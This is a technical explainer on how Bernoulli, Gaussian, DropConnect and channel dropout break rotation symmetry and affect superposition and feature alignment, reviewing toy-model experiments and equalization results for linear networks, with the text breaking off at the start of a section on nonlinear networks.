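# How Bernoulli dropout, Gaussian dropout, DropConnect and channel dropout affect which basis a neural network prefers

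## What a privileged basis is and what each dropout variant does

Dropout is a family of methods for training neural networks that apply random noise to the network's internal values at every training step, but not after training. It is meant to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. Most versions disturb each coordinate separately, so that at a given step some units are set to zero and the rest stay active. A layer's internal state is a vector, and its coordinates depend on the coordinate system used to describe it. The noise is applied in one particular system, and that choice might still affect the network after training.

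Whether training favours the units' own axes matters to interpretability research, which studies a network's weights and activations to work out what the network computes. If it does, an analyst can start by examining individual units. Otherwise, a single unit may be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of units, and the analyst has to find the meaningful directions some other way.

### Features, rotations and axes

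A hidden layer of d units turns each input into d numbers, its activations, which form a vector h in a space with one axis per unit. A unit is one coordinate of the layer, usually called a neuron when the layer is fully connected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out much of the vocabulary for describing this space. It defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word. If features with values x₁, x₂, … have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Each unit's axis is one of infinitely many directions, and nothing in this description makes a feature line up with it.

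Suppose the layer is linear, with no activation function, so it computes h = Wx, and the next layer computes Vh. Let R be a rotation, which here means any matrix with RᵀR = I, including reflections. Replacing W by RW and V by VRᵀ rotates every activation vector by R but leaves the output unchanged, since VRᵀRWx = VWx. The sum of the squared weights, which training often penalizes to keep weights small, does not change either. The layer therefore has rotation symmetry, meaning that rotating its activations, and the weights around it to match, changes neither the function nor the training objective. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about word embeddings, with any invertible matrix in place of R. Invertible matrices also preserve the function, but they can change the penalty on the weights, so rotations are safer to work with.

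The same paper includes a small network in which the symmetry is easy to check. The ReLU output model compresses many sparse features x through a narrow linear layer, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Substituting for h gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Rotating the hidden layer with a rotation matrix R changes W to RW but leaves the output the same, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. The ReLU acts only on the outputs, so the hidden axes are arbitrary.

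A ReLU on the hidden layer breaks the symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No single adjustment of the next layer's weights can correct for this difference for all inputs, because ReLU discards different information in each case.

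A privileged basis is a set of axes that something in the architecture or training singles out by breaking rotation symmetry. These are usually, but not always, the units' own axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), a small network trained on handwritten digits applied the activation function tanh along 48 chosen vectors in a layer of 24 units. After training, the representations aligned or anti-aligned with those vectors rather than the units' axes. This pattern appeared only after training, which is good evidence that the activation function produced it.

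### Privileged is not the same as aligned

A basis can be privileged without each unit standing for one feature. Features are basis-aligned if their directions lie along the axes. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment, and that it is only a minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense. A source of asymmetry can draw features towards the axes or push them away, towards directions that mix many units. Either departure from symmetry would show that the axes are special.

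Conversely, a single feature aligned with an axis is only weak evidence of a privileged basis. In a layer with full rotation symmetry, all orientations are equally good, and one training run may put a feature close to an axis by chance. Repeating the run from other random starting weights would scatter that feature over all orientations. Consistently finding more alignment than chance would produce, over many features or many runs, is much stronger evidence.

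The axes can matter within each of two networks even if the networks' units represent different things, although people sometimes include agreement between networks in the idea of a privileged basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the bases of trained networks are not rotation invariant, so an arbitrary rotation cannot replace the units' axes. However, at all but the narrowest widths, individual units matched less well between pairs of trained networks than between pairs of untrained ones.

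A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Reading out one feature then picks up some of the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. They trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the model represented the two most important in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, ReLU output models began to store extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs, in which the two features have opposite directions.

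Those pairs show why superposition and alignment need separate tests. Four features in two dimensions are in superposition, but they can all lie along the axes if they form two antipodal pairs. Two orthogonal features, each at 45 degrees to both axes, are not in superposition, but each unit responds to both. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features because a rotation can make units polysemantic (responsive to several features) while the features stay orthogonal. An analyst who finds a polysemantic unit therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the layer's features are in superposition or only rotated away from the axes.

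### The noise schemes

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Each time they presented a training case, they omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5. At test time they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many units were active. They wanted to prevent units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units.

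In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the general formula, which multiplies the activations by independent Bernoulli variables, each 0 or 1. They write p for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas p here is the dropout rate, the probability of setting it to zero. They also note an equivalent version that scales up the surviving activations during training and leaves the weights unchanged at test time. Each unit's random multiplier is then 1/(1−p) if it survives and 0 otherwise. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance λ = p/(1−p), which is the noise strength. A rate of 0.5 gives λ = 1, and a rate of 0.2 gives λ = 0.25.

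The same paper proposed a variant that doesn't set activations to zero, now usually called Gaussian dropout. It multiplies each activation by a normally distributed random number with mean 1. If that number has variance p/(1−p), the noise has the same mean and variance as Bernoulli dropout at rate p, and only the shape of its distribution differs. In both schemes, the typical size of the noise is proportional to the activation, so a unit with zero activation receives none.

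DropConnect, proposed by Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, zeroes each weight of a fully connected layer independently, with a fresh mask for every training example. Dropping a unit, by contrast, amounts to deleting a whole column of the next layer's weight matrix or, for a ReLU unit, a whole row of its own layer's matrix. For an input v, the rescaled DropConnect noise reaching output unit i has variance λ ΣⱼWᵢⱼ²vⱼ² before the activation function. Because this variance depends on the weights as well as the incoming activations, DropConnect's effect on the axes needs separate analysis.

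Channel dropout drops whole channels of a convolutional layer, each of which holds one value per image position. In *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) found that ordinary dropout on such a layer generally lengthened training without preventing overfitting. They attributed this to neighbouring positions in a channel having nearly the same value. If dropout removes one, its neighbour still passes back nearly the same gradient, so the effect is close to a change of learning rate. They proposed SpatialDropout, which makes one random draw per channel and applies it at every position, so that channels are dropped the way units are in ordinary dropout. For 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, that means 64 draws instead of 65,536.

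Isotropic additive noise, which is not a form of dropout, serves as the comparison case. It adds independent normal noise with the same variance σ² to every unit, regardless of the unit's activation. The table shows all five schemes in the same notation, where the multipliers m have mean 1 and the variables ε are standard normal.

| Scheme | Noisy value during training | Random draws per example |
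|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | mᵢhᵢ, where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) otherwise | one per unit |
| Gaussian dropout | mᵢhᵢ, where mᵢ is normal with mean 1 and variance λ | one per unit |
| DropConnect | Σⱼ mᵢⱼWᵢⱼvⱼ, where mᵢⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) otherwise | one per weight |
| Channel dropout | m_c times the value at each position of channel c, with m_c distributed as in Bernoulli dropout | one per channel |
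| Isotropic additive noise | hᵢ + σεᵢ | one per unit |

### A test for rotation symmetry

A noise scheme respects rotation if rotating a vector before applying the noise gives the same distribution as rotating it afterward. In symbols, N(Rh) and R·N(h) have the same distribution for every vector h and every rotation R, where N(h) is the noisy version of h. A linear layer keeps its rotational symmetry under such noise. After the substitution described earlier, the next layer computes VRᵀN(RWx), which has the same distribution as VN(Wx), so the expected loss is the same in every orientation.

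The covariance of the noise, the matrix of variances and covariances between coordinates, gives a quick way to apply the test. A scheme that respects rotation must satisfy

Cov N(Rh) = R · Cov N(h) · Rᵀ.

Independent multipliers, whether Bernoulli or Gaussian, give the covariance λ·diag(hᵢ²), a matrix with λhᵢ² down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating this matrix generally produces entries off the diagonal, whereas applying dropout to the rotated vector never does, so dropout fails the test. Isotropic noise has covariance σ²I, which rotation leaves unchanged because Rσ²IRᵀ = σ²I. Matching covariances are necessary but not sufficient. Independent uniform noise also has a covariance proportional to I, but in two dimensions its points fill a square, which changes when rotated. Isotropic normal noise passes the full test because rotation leaves its whole distribution unchanged. A single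 multiplier shared by the whole vector gives λhhᵀ and passes exactly, because scaling a vector and then rotating it is the same as rotating it and then scaling it.

The smallest example has two units. Let h = (1, 0), and rotate it by 45 degrees to (1/√2, 1/√2). Before the rotation, dropout gives a variance of λ in the first coordinate and none in the second. Symmetry requires the noise to rotate with the vector, which would give a covariance matrix with λ/2 in all four entries. Dropout on the rotated vector instead gives diag(λ/2, λ/2), with zeros off the diagonal.

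At a dropout rate of 0.5, applying noise and then rotating gives (0, 0) or (√2, √2) with equal probability, so every outcome lies on the line through h. Rotating first and then applying noise adds two outcomes off that line, (√2, 0) and (0, √2), and all four are equally likely. The total variance is λ in both orders. When the vector lies on the axis, all the noise falls along the vector's own direction and changes only its length. When the vector is at 45 degrees, half the variance falls along its direction and half at right angles to it, where the noise can disturb whatever else the layer stores there.

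Some multiplicative noise does respect rotation, depending on how the multipliers vary together. *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout* (Pal, Lane and colleagues, 2019) describes dropout schemes by the mean and covariance of their masks. After rescaling to mean 1, let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance between the multipliers of units i and j. The noise covariance then has entries Cᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ. Independent multipliers make C diagonal, one shared multiplier makes all its entries equal, and groups of units that share a multiplier make it block diagonal. Only the version with equal entries respects rotation. If a vector on the first axis is rotated to a unit vector r with no zero coordinates, the noise covariance rotates with it only if Cᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ = C₁₁rᵢrⱼ for every pair of units, so every entry of C must equal C₁₁.

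Pal and colleagues show that, for squared loss with dropout just before a final linear layer, the covariance determines the penalty that the noise adds to the training objective. A broken symmetry in the covariance can therefore change which solutions training favors.

Dropout preserves some symmetries. Reordering the units of a layer makes no difference to it, because all the multipliers have the same distribution. Flipping the sign of a coordinate makes no difference either, because the multiplier acts the same way on h and −h. These operations and their combinations are the only symmetries left. To see why, consider a vector on a single axis, where the noise covariance has one nonzero entry. If R is a symmetry of dropout, the rotated covariance must also be diagonal, which happens only if R sends that axis to a coordinate axis, possibly reversed. For two units this leaves the eight symmetries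 of a square, and for three the 48 symmetries of a cube.

Dropout at a uniform rate thus singles out the axes as a set, but doesn't distinguish one axis from another or the positive direction of an axis from the negative. A ReLU has less symmetry, because swapping units still makes no difference but flipping a unit's sign does. If a trained network's features lie along the positive directions of the axes, dropout alone cannot explain it. Unequal dropout rates, which Hinton and colleagues mention as a possible refinement, would also distinguish between units.

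The special axes are those along which the mask operates. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (2017) proposed expressing the data in any chosen basis, dropping components there, and converting back. Ordinary dropout is the special case that uses the units' own axes. In the paper's simulations, the basis was replaced with a new random one after every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the noise favoured no fixed set of axes over the whole of training.

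### Three views of the effect

Ordinary dropout provably breaks rotation symmetry, but how this affects learned features is disputed. One view is that dropout aligns features with single units because, as Hinton and colleagues argued, each unit has to be useful even when others are dropped. Another is that dropout spreads features evenly over many units. This view draws on a result for linear networks, discussed by Pal and colleagues, that the best weights under dropout make every unit contribute equally. A third view is that dropout matters little compared with the activation function and the optimizer. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) supports this view. It provisionally attributes the axis-aligned outliers in the language models trained for the paper to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update of each weight separately.

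## The view that dropout makes features line up with single units

The best evidence for this view comes from two small experiments on the ReLU output model, both published as informal forum posts by May 2023. Without dropout, the model's hidden layer has full rotation symmetry, so if features line up with the axes when that layer uses dropout, dropout is the likely cause.

With dropout, the output becomes x′ = ReLU(WᵀMWx + b), where M is a diagonal matrix containing a fresh random multiplier for each hidden unit. Because this noise is not rotationally invariant, the expected loss can now depend on how the features are oriented.

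Elhage and colleagues generate synthetic training data by setting each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawing its value uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature probability is the chance that a feature is active, so a low value means sparse features and a value of 1 means dense ones. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's squared error multiplied by a number called its importance.

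In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, Neel Nanda proposed, as an open problem, putting dropout on the hidden layer and checking whether the geometric arrangements survive and whether the feature directions become more or less aligned with the axes. He had earlier tried putting a ReLU on the hidden layer, but the model learned a hidden bias so large that every ReLU always fired, which made the layer linear again. Training can therefore cancel some sources of asymmetry. Dropout is harder to cancel in this way, because the multiplier would also act on the added bias and make the noise larger.

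### Fewer features, lying along the axes

Edoardo Pona, in *Superposition and Dropout*, kept the original set-up, including features of unequal importance, and added dropout to the hidden layer. His smallest models had five features and two hidden units. Without dropout, the model behaved as in the original work, storing all five features as a regular pentagon when they were sparsest. With dropout at a rate of 0.4, greater sparsity still produced more superposition, but the model never stored all five features or went beyond antipodal pairs. The directions it used lay along the two axes.

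Models with 20 features and five hidden units also showed less superposition under dropout when features were very sparse. Pona also computed the number of dimensions per feature, which is the number of hidden units divided by the sum of the squared weights. A fully represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. Dropout generally raised the number of dimensions per feature.

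These models were also less accurate. Pona called their dropout rate of 0.4 "quite aggressive", and longer training did not bring them up to the performance of models without dropout. At a rate of 0.15, both performance and superposition were between those of the 0.4 models and the models without dropout. A model that has learned little will naturally store few features, so poor training might have caused the drop in superposition. To check, Pona compared the dropout model with a model without dropout at the point where the two performed equally well. The model without dropout still had much more superposition, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

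The one exception was that dropout slightly increased superposition when features were dense and differed in importance. The dropout model kept weak versions of the less important features, which the ordinary model left out. This also happened in models without a ReLU, but not when all features were equally important. Pona's tentative explanation is that the output bias, which dropout does not affect, supplies part of each important feature's value, so the corresponding weights shrink. Smaller weights would cause less interference, leaving room for weak versions of other features.

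The evidence on alignment is weaker than the evidence on superposition, because it consists of pictures of the two-unit models. Randomly oriented perpendicular directions fall within 5 degrees of the axes about one time in nine, so a single aligned picture could be luck. Pona found alignment at several levels of sparsity, and luck probably doesn't explain them all, but he didn't report how often alignment occurred over repeated runs.

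### Orientation over many trained models

The second experiment included those repeated runs and directly answered Nanda's question. All features were equally important, so any stored feature could represent the orientation of the whole arrangement. For each trained model, the experimenter picked the feature with the longest weight vector, to be sure that the model had stored it, and recorded that vector's direction.

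Without dropout, the feature directions from a large sample of two-unit models were spread uniformly around the circle, as rotation symmetry predicts. With dropout and a feature probability of 0.2, the directions lay away from the axes at low dropout rates and clustered on them at rates above about 50%. This alignment surprised the experimenter, who had expected dropout either to do little or to push features away from the axes. It also appeared in models with more hidden units, again only above about 50%. With dense features, the effect disappeared or became much weaker, which the experimenter could not explain.

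The uniform result without dropout makes this a much stronger test of the symmetry than Pona's pictures. It also makes the avoidance at low dropout rates evidence of a privileged basis, even though that avoidance counts against the view that dropout aligns features with units. Someone who looked only for alignment would have missed weak dropout's effect on the basis.

Choosing the longest vector is a weaker part of the method, because under dropout weight vectors may grow longest in the directions that the noise favours. The longest vector would then be better aligned than a typical feature in the same model. Plots of the full weight matrices at high dropout rates suggest that more than one feature per model was aligned, but the experimenter reported no numerical measure of this.

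One reader of the post plotted the kurtosis of the hidden activations, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and found that it rose with the dropout rate. Alignment would raise kurtosis because a unit that carries only one or two sparse features is usually near zero and occasionally large. But dropout also reduces the number of features stored, which would raise kurtosis in any orientation. The check is therefore consistent with the main result but adds little evidence for it.

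The two experiments mostly agree on superposition. Dropout generally increased the number of dimensions per feature in the second experiment too, although at low dropout rates and certain levels of sparsity, the features were packed more tightly than without dropout.

### Where the two experiments differ

Pona saw features align with single units at a dropout rate of 0.4, whereas in the second experiment they aligned only above about 0.5 and avoided the axes at low rates. Pona described performance and superposition at 0.15 but not alignment, so the two results conflict only at moderate rates, and perhaps only over the rate at which features switch from avoiding the axes to aligning with them.

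Unequal feature importance could explain why the change happens at a lower dropout rate. Directions in a regular pentagon are separated by multiples of 72 degrees and the axes by multiples of 90, so at most one of the pentagon's features can lie on an axis. All the features can align with the axes in two dimensions only if the model stops representing the fifth. With unequal importance, losing that feature adds little error. In the 20-feature models of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the fifth is about a quarter as important as the first. With equal importance, losing any feature adds the same error, and it may take stronger dropout to break up the pentagon. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why weak dropout should push features away from the axes. Training models with equal and unequal importance at a dropout rate of 0.4,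 with everything else fixed, would test it with little compute.

The optimizer is another possible difference, and neither post names the one it used. It could matter because Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream to Adam. Pona said he used exactly the original set-up apart from dropout. *Toy Model of Superposition*, a browser version of the same model, uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, but this does not establish what Pona used. In the second experiment, the directions were uniform without dropout, so the optimizer alone did not produce a visible preference. It might still have strengthened or weakened the effect of dropout, and only a run with a different optimizer could settle that.

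Both experiments are informal, use tiny models and artificial data, and report no error bars or formal tests. Both also use a linear hidden layer. Nanda's list gives the main places where a transformer compresses features linearly: the queries, keys and values of its attention heads, and the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The results may carry over to dropout applied in those places, but they are much weaker evidence about a layer with its own ReLU, which already singles out the axes. Alignment in the second experiment began at a dropout rate of about 0.5, the rate Hinton and colleagues used for hidden units, so a network trained with much weaker dropout might show no alignment, or even avoidance.

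### Does spreading a feature expose it to more damage?

Pona's explanation for why dropout discourages superposition would also account for features lining up with single units. If a feature is spread over n units and each is dropped with probability p, all of them survive with probability (1−p)ⁿ. For four units and a dropout rate of 0.5, that is 1/16, compared with 1/2 for a feature on a single unit. A network could therefore keep its features intact more often by giving each one its own unit.

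The trouble is that partial damage is not the same as failure. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and the network reads it by projecting the noisy activations onto the feature's direction. On a single unit, the reading is that unit's multiplier, which has variance λ. At a rate of 0.5, where λ = 1, the reading is either 0 or 2. Spread evenly over four units, the activation vector is (½, ½, ½, ½), and the reading is

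(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄)/4,

which has variance λ/4. The chance of losing the feature completely falls from 1/2 to 1/16. The most likely result, with probability 6/16, is that two units survive, and the reading is then exactly right. When all four survive, the reading is 2, twice the true value, because dropout scales up the survivors. For the feature on its own, spreading is clearly better.

The argument therefore requires a further disadvantage to spreading a feature across units, and interference with other features is the natural candidate. In the earlier example, a feature lies at 45 degrees to both axes of a two-unit layer, and with a dropout rate of 0.5, dropping only the second unit leaves the activation vector (√2, 0). A second feature at right angles to the first, in the direction (1/√2, −1/√2), then has a reading of 1, as if it were present at full strength, even though it is absent.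 If both features lie on the axes, dropping a unit can remove one feature but cannot activate the other.

To compare this cost with the benefit, add up the error over all the features the layer stores. The noise on unit k has variance λhₖ², and feature i picks it up in proportion to Wₖᵢ², the squared weight connecting the two. If the readout is linear, the total expected squared error from dropout is

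λ Σₖ hₖ² (Σᵢ Wₖᵢ²).

In some arrangements the inner sum has the same value c for every unit, so the total error is λc‖h‖². These include a full set of perpendicular features, two antipodal pairs in two dimensions, and a regular pentagon. Rotating any of them changes neither c nor the length of h, so the total error is the same in every orientation. In the four-unit example, spreading the feature evenly across the units cuts its own error from λ to λ/4 but adds λ/4 to the error of each of three other features that are perpendicular to it and spread just as evenly, so the total remains λ.

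With a linear readout, interference cancels the advantage of spreading features across units but gives no reason to prefer the axes. If the layer has more units than features, spreading can work better, because some of the noise falls in directions that no feature uses. The ReLU at the output can make one arrangement better than the other, since it removes negative errors and lets positive ones through. A full explanation also has to account for both halves of the second experiment. The (1−p)ⁿ argument favours single units at every dropout rate above zero, so it predicts alignment under weak dropout, where the experiment found avoidance of the axes.

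The same formula better explains why dropout reduces superposition. In these evenly arranged layers, c is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units, which is the inverse of Pona's dimensions per feature. For unit-length features in two dimensions, c is 1 for two perpendicular features, 2 for two antipodal pairs and 2.5 for a pentagon. Each extra feature adds a reading that the noise can disturb. The output ReLU makes the actual penalties smaller, because many of the errors fall on readings already well below zero, but the linear calculation shows why the penalty is larger in a layer with more features per dimension.

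In reply to a reader, Pona wrote that dropout varies the direction that represents each feature, so features cannot be packed as closely. In the pentagon, for example, if one feature lies on the first axis, its neighbour points to about (0.31, 0.95). Dropout at a rate of 0.4 removes the second unit and keeps the first 24% of the time. The neighbour's activation vector then lies entirely on the first axis, where it is indistinguishable from a weak instance of the first feature.

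### Less superposition does not imply alignment

Alignment with the axes would not necessarily give each feature its own unit, since the two features of an antipodal pair can share an axis. Features can also share a unit when a model has enough units to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on such models, in which random starting weights can lead several features to the same unit and noise during training can preserve that arrangement. Units may therefore have several meanings even when features lie along the axes.

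Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work concerns only superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether a set of four input bits contained an odd number of ones. The hidden layers had between 16 and 128 units, and the dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9.

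To count features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that writes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They defined the number of effective features as F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation. If k directions share the activation equally, F equals k, and if one direction dominates, F is close to 1. F does not depend on whether the directions lie along the units' axes, so it tests the claim about superposition separately from the claim about alignment.

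The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%, and fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones. Accuracy also fell, so part of the drop in features may reflect networks that had learned less. Bereska and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary, but it extends Pona's finding about superposition to networks trained on a different task and measured in a different way.

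They propose, however, that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units so that it survives when some of them are missing, which is nearly the opposite of alignment. These redundant copies use up the layer's capacity, so the network stops representing its less essential features. On this account, dropout reduces superposition by spreading features out, so a fall in the number of features is not by itself evidence that the remaining ones have aligned with single units.

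## The view that dropout spreads features evenly over units

This view has its strongest support in linear networks, where the effect of dropout on the training objective has an exact formula. In this formula, dropout increases the objective by an amount that depends on the layer's orientation, and the increase is smallest when all units contribute equally.

### The penalty that dropout adds

Suppose dropout multiplies each activation hᵢ in a layer by an independent random number mᵢ with mean 1 and variance λ, and a linear readout U then produces the output. Let uᵢ be column i of U, the outgoing weight vector of unit i. The noisy output Σᵢ mᵢhᵢuᵢ differs from the noiseless output Uh by Σᵢ (mᵢ − 1)hᵢuᵢ.

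The expected squared error against a target y is the noiseless error ‖y − Uh‖² plus the expected squared length of this difference. The cross term between the two vanishes because mᵢ − 1 averages to zero. Inside the squared length, products of noise from different units also average to zero, because the multipliers are independent. What remains for each unit is λhᵢ²‖uᵢ‖². Averaging over the data, dropout adds

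λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² E[hᵢ²]

to the loss. A unit is expensive if it is often strongly active and the output also depends heavily on it. This is the same quantity as the readout error calculated earlier for the toy model, now written for any layer with a linear readout.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, derive the same penalty for deep nonlinear networks with dropout on the last hidden layer. To test whether the penalty could replace dropout, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, either with dropout or with the penalty added to the loss and no noise. The two versions reached similar test accuracy at each dropout rate, above 88%, compared with 79% for a network with neither. Adding a second term from their analysis, proportional to the learning rate, improved accuracy only marginally.

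Pal and colleagues give the general formula for multipliers that vary together. For a mask covariance C, the penalty is

Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ) E[hᵢhⱼ] = ⟨C, UᵀU ⊙ E[hhᵀ]⟩,

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and the angle brackets add up the products of matching entries. (They sum over the training examples instead of averaging, which changes only the scale.) Independent multipliers have C = λI, which gives the simpler formula above. If all units share one multiplier, the penalty becomes λE‖Uh‖², which is the same in every orientation. Dropping units in blocks gives one term per block, and Pal and colleagues also prove that DropConnect on a linear layer's incoming weights adds the same penalty as dropout on its units.

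### Why the best linear network is equalized

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out which weights minimize the loss plus the penalty. They started with a linear autoencoder with tied weights, in which one matrix U both encodes and decodes. The hidden layer is h = Uᵀx and the output is UUᵀx, so uᵢ, the i-th column of U, holds both the incoming and the outgoing weights of unit i. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and each have a mean square of 1, so E[xxᵀ] = I. Then E[hᵢ²] = ‖uᵢ‖², and the penalty is λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖⁴.

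As in the ReLU output model, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output or the ordinary loss. But the penalty depends on the orientation, so the best solution must have an orientation that minimizes the penalty.

To find that orientation, treat ‖uᵢ‖² as the load on unit i. Rotation moves load between units but keeps the total, T = Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖², fixed. For r units, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

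Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖⁴ ≥ T²/r,

with equality only when every unit has the same load. Mianjy and colleagues call such a layer equalized.

They also proved that some rotation always achieves this. Adding up the r unit-length eigenvectors of UᵀU and dividing by √r gives a direction that carries the average load, T/r. Making that direction the first axis gives the first unit its equal share, and repeating the step in the remaining dimensions does the same for the other units. Every global optimum is therefore equalized, since otherwise a rotation would lower the penalty without changing the loss. The same holds for every local minimum, at any dropout rate above zero, because if two units have different loads, a small rotation in their plane can shift some load from the heavier to the lighter, lowering the penalty.

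With separate incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, the penalty becomes λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², and the load on a unit is the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖. Rotation alone can't equalize every pair of weight matrices, but for every function the network can compute, some pair that computes it is equalized. The global optimum is again equalized, and its penalty is

(λ/r) ‖UVᵀ‖*²,

where ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the network transmits each of its independent input directions. Penalizing their sum shrinks them all and can reduce the weakest to zero. In this setting, then, dropout can make a network transmit fewer directions while sharing the load over all its units. Bereska and colleagues proposed a similar combination, fewer features with more redundancy, for nonlinear networks.

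Gradient descent also found these solutions in practice. Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, using λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to dropout rates of about 9%, 33% and 50%. Averaged over 50 runs, the objective converged to the theoretical optimum. The variance of the loads across units fell steadily to zero at all three dropout rates, and it fell faster at higher rates.

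*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) extended the analysis to linear networks with dropout on each of several hidden layers. For a given overall function, the smallest possible penalty is at least a constant times a squared nuclear norm, and a network reaches that bound only if it is equalized in a sense that covers paths through all the layers. Mianjy and Arora left open whether every function has an equalized implementation in a deep network, but proved that the optimum is equalized when the strongest direction in the task is sufficiently stronger than the second strongest, which is always true for networks with a single output.

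### Three cases with two units

The smallest examples show what equalization does to features. Take the tied autoencoder with two hidden units and λ = 1, and let it store two orthogonal features whose direction vectors have squared lengths a and b. These squared lengths are the features' squared strengths. If the first feature makes an angle φ with the first axis, the loads on the two units are

a cos²φ + b sin²φ and a sin²φ + b cos²φ.

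Squaring and adding them gives the penalty:

(a + b)²/2 + (a − b)² cos²(2φ)/2.

Only the second term depends on the orientation. It is largest when the features lie on the axes and zero when they are at 45 degrees.

| Features stored | Penalty on the axes | Penalty at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, squared strength 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two orthogonal features, squared strengths 4 and 1 | 17 | 12.5 |
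| Two orthogonal features, squared strengths 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

A single feature on an axis puts a load of 1 on one unit and 0 on the other, so the penalty is 1² + 0² = 1. On the diagonal, it puts a load of 1/2 on each unit, and the penalty falls to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Two features with squared strengths 4 and 1 give a penalty of 4² + 1² = 17 on the axes and 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5 at 45 degrees, about a quarter less. When the two features are equally strong, the loads are equal at every angle, so the penalty doesn't favour any orientation.

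In the first two cases, dropout privileges the units' basis but pushes features off its axes, because the loss is highest when features lie along them. This is the opposite of alignment, but it depends on the same broken symmetry.

The table holds the strengths fixed, but training can also change them. Suppose the task calls for squared strengths of 4 and 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared shortfalls from those values. If the features have to stay on the axes, the best squared strengths are 2 and 1/2, for a total objective of 8.5. The optimum that Mianjy and colleagues derive drops the weaker feature and places the stronger one at 45 degrees with a squared strength of 8/3, which lowers the objective to about 6.3. Both units then respond only to the stronger feature.

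### How much equalization decides

Equalization requires a single feature in a layer of r units to have the same weight on every unit, apart from the signs, which fixes its orientation almost completely. As in the earlier four-unit example, spreading a feature of unit length evenly reduces its penalty, here from λ on a single axis to λ/r. Pal and colleagues also point out that, at a fixed dropout rate, adding enough units makes the smallest possible penalty for any given output approach zero. In a wide layer, spreading can therefore remove almost all of the penalty from the noise.

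With many features, equal loads leave much more freedom in how the features are oriented. A rotation of ten units has 45 independent angles, and giving all ten units the same load imposes nine conditions. If the features fill the layer and differ in strength, this typically leaves a 36-dimensional family of orientations with exactly the same loss and penalty. If they fill the layer and are equally strong, every orientation has the same loss and penalty, including the one in which each feature has its own unit. Dropout's penalty then has no effect on whether features align with the axes, and even a weak influence from elsewhere in training could determine the orientation.

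Dropout also equalizes the loads on units, which doesn't require spreading each feature evenly. For example, if a layer of three units has three orthogonal features with squared strengths 3, 2 and 1, each unit should carry a load of 2. One solution leaves the middle feature alone on the second axis and puts the other two at 45 degrees between the first and third, so that those units each carry (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Another splits the middle feature evenly between the second and third units and gives each of the other two features some weight on all three. Both have a penalty of 12λ, compared with 14λ when every feature has its own unit. One perfectly aligned feature in a trained linear layer therefore doesn't show that dropout failed to equalize the loads.

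### Copies of units in nonlinear networks

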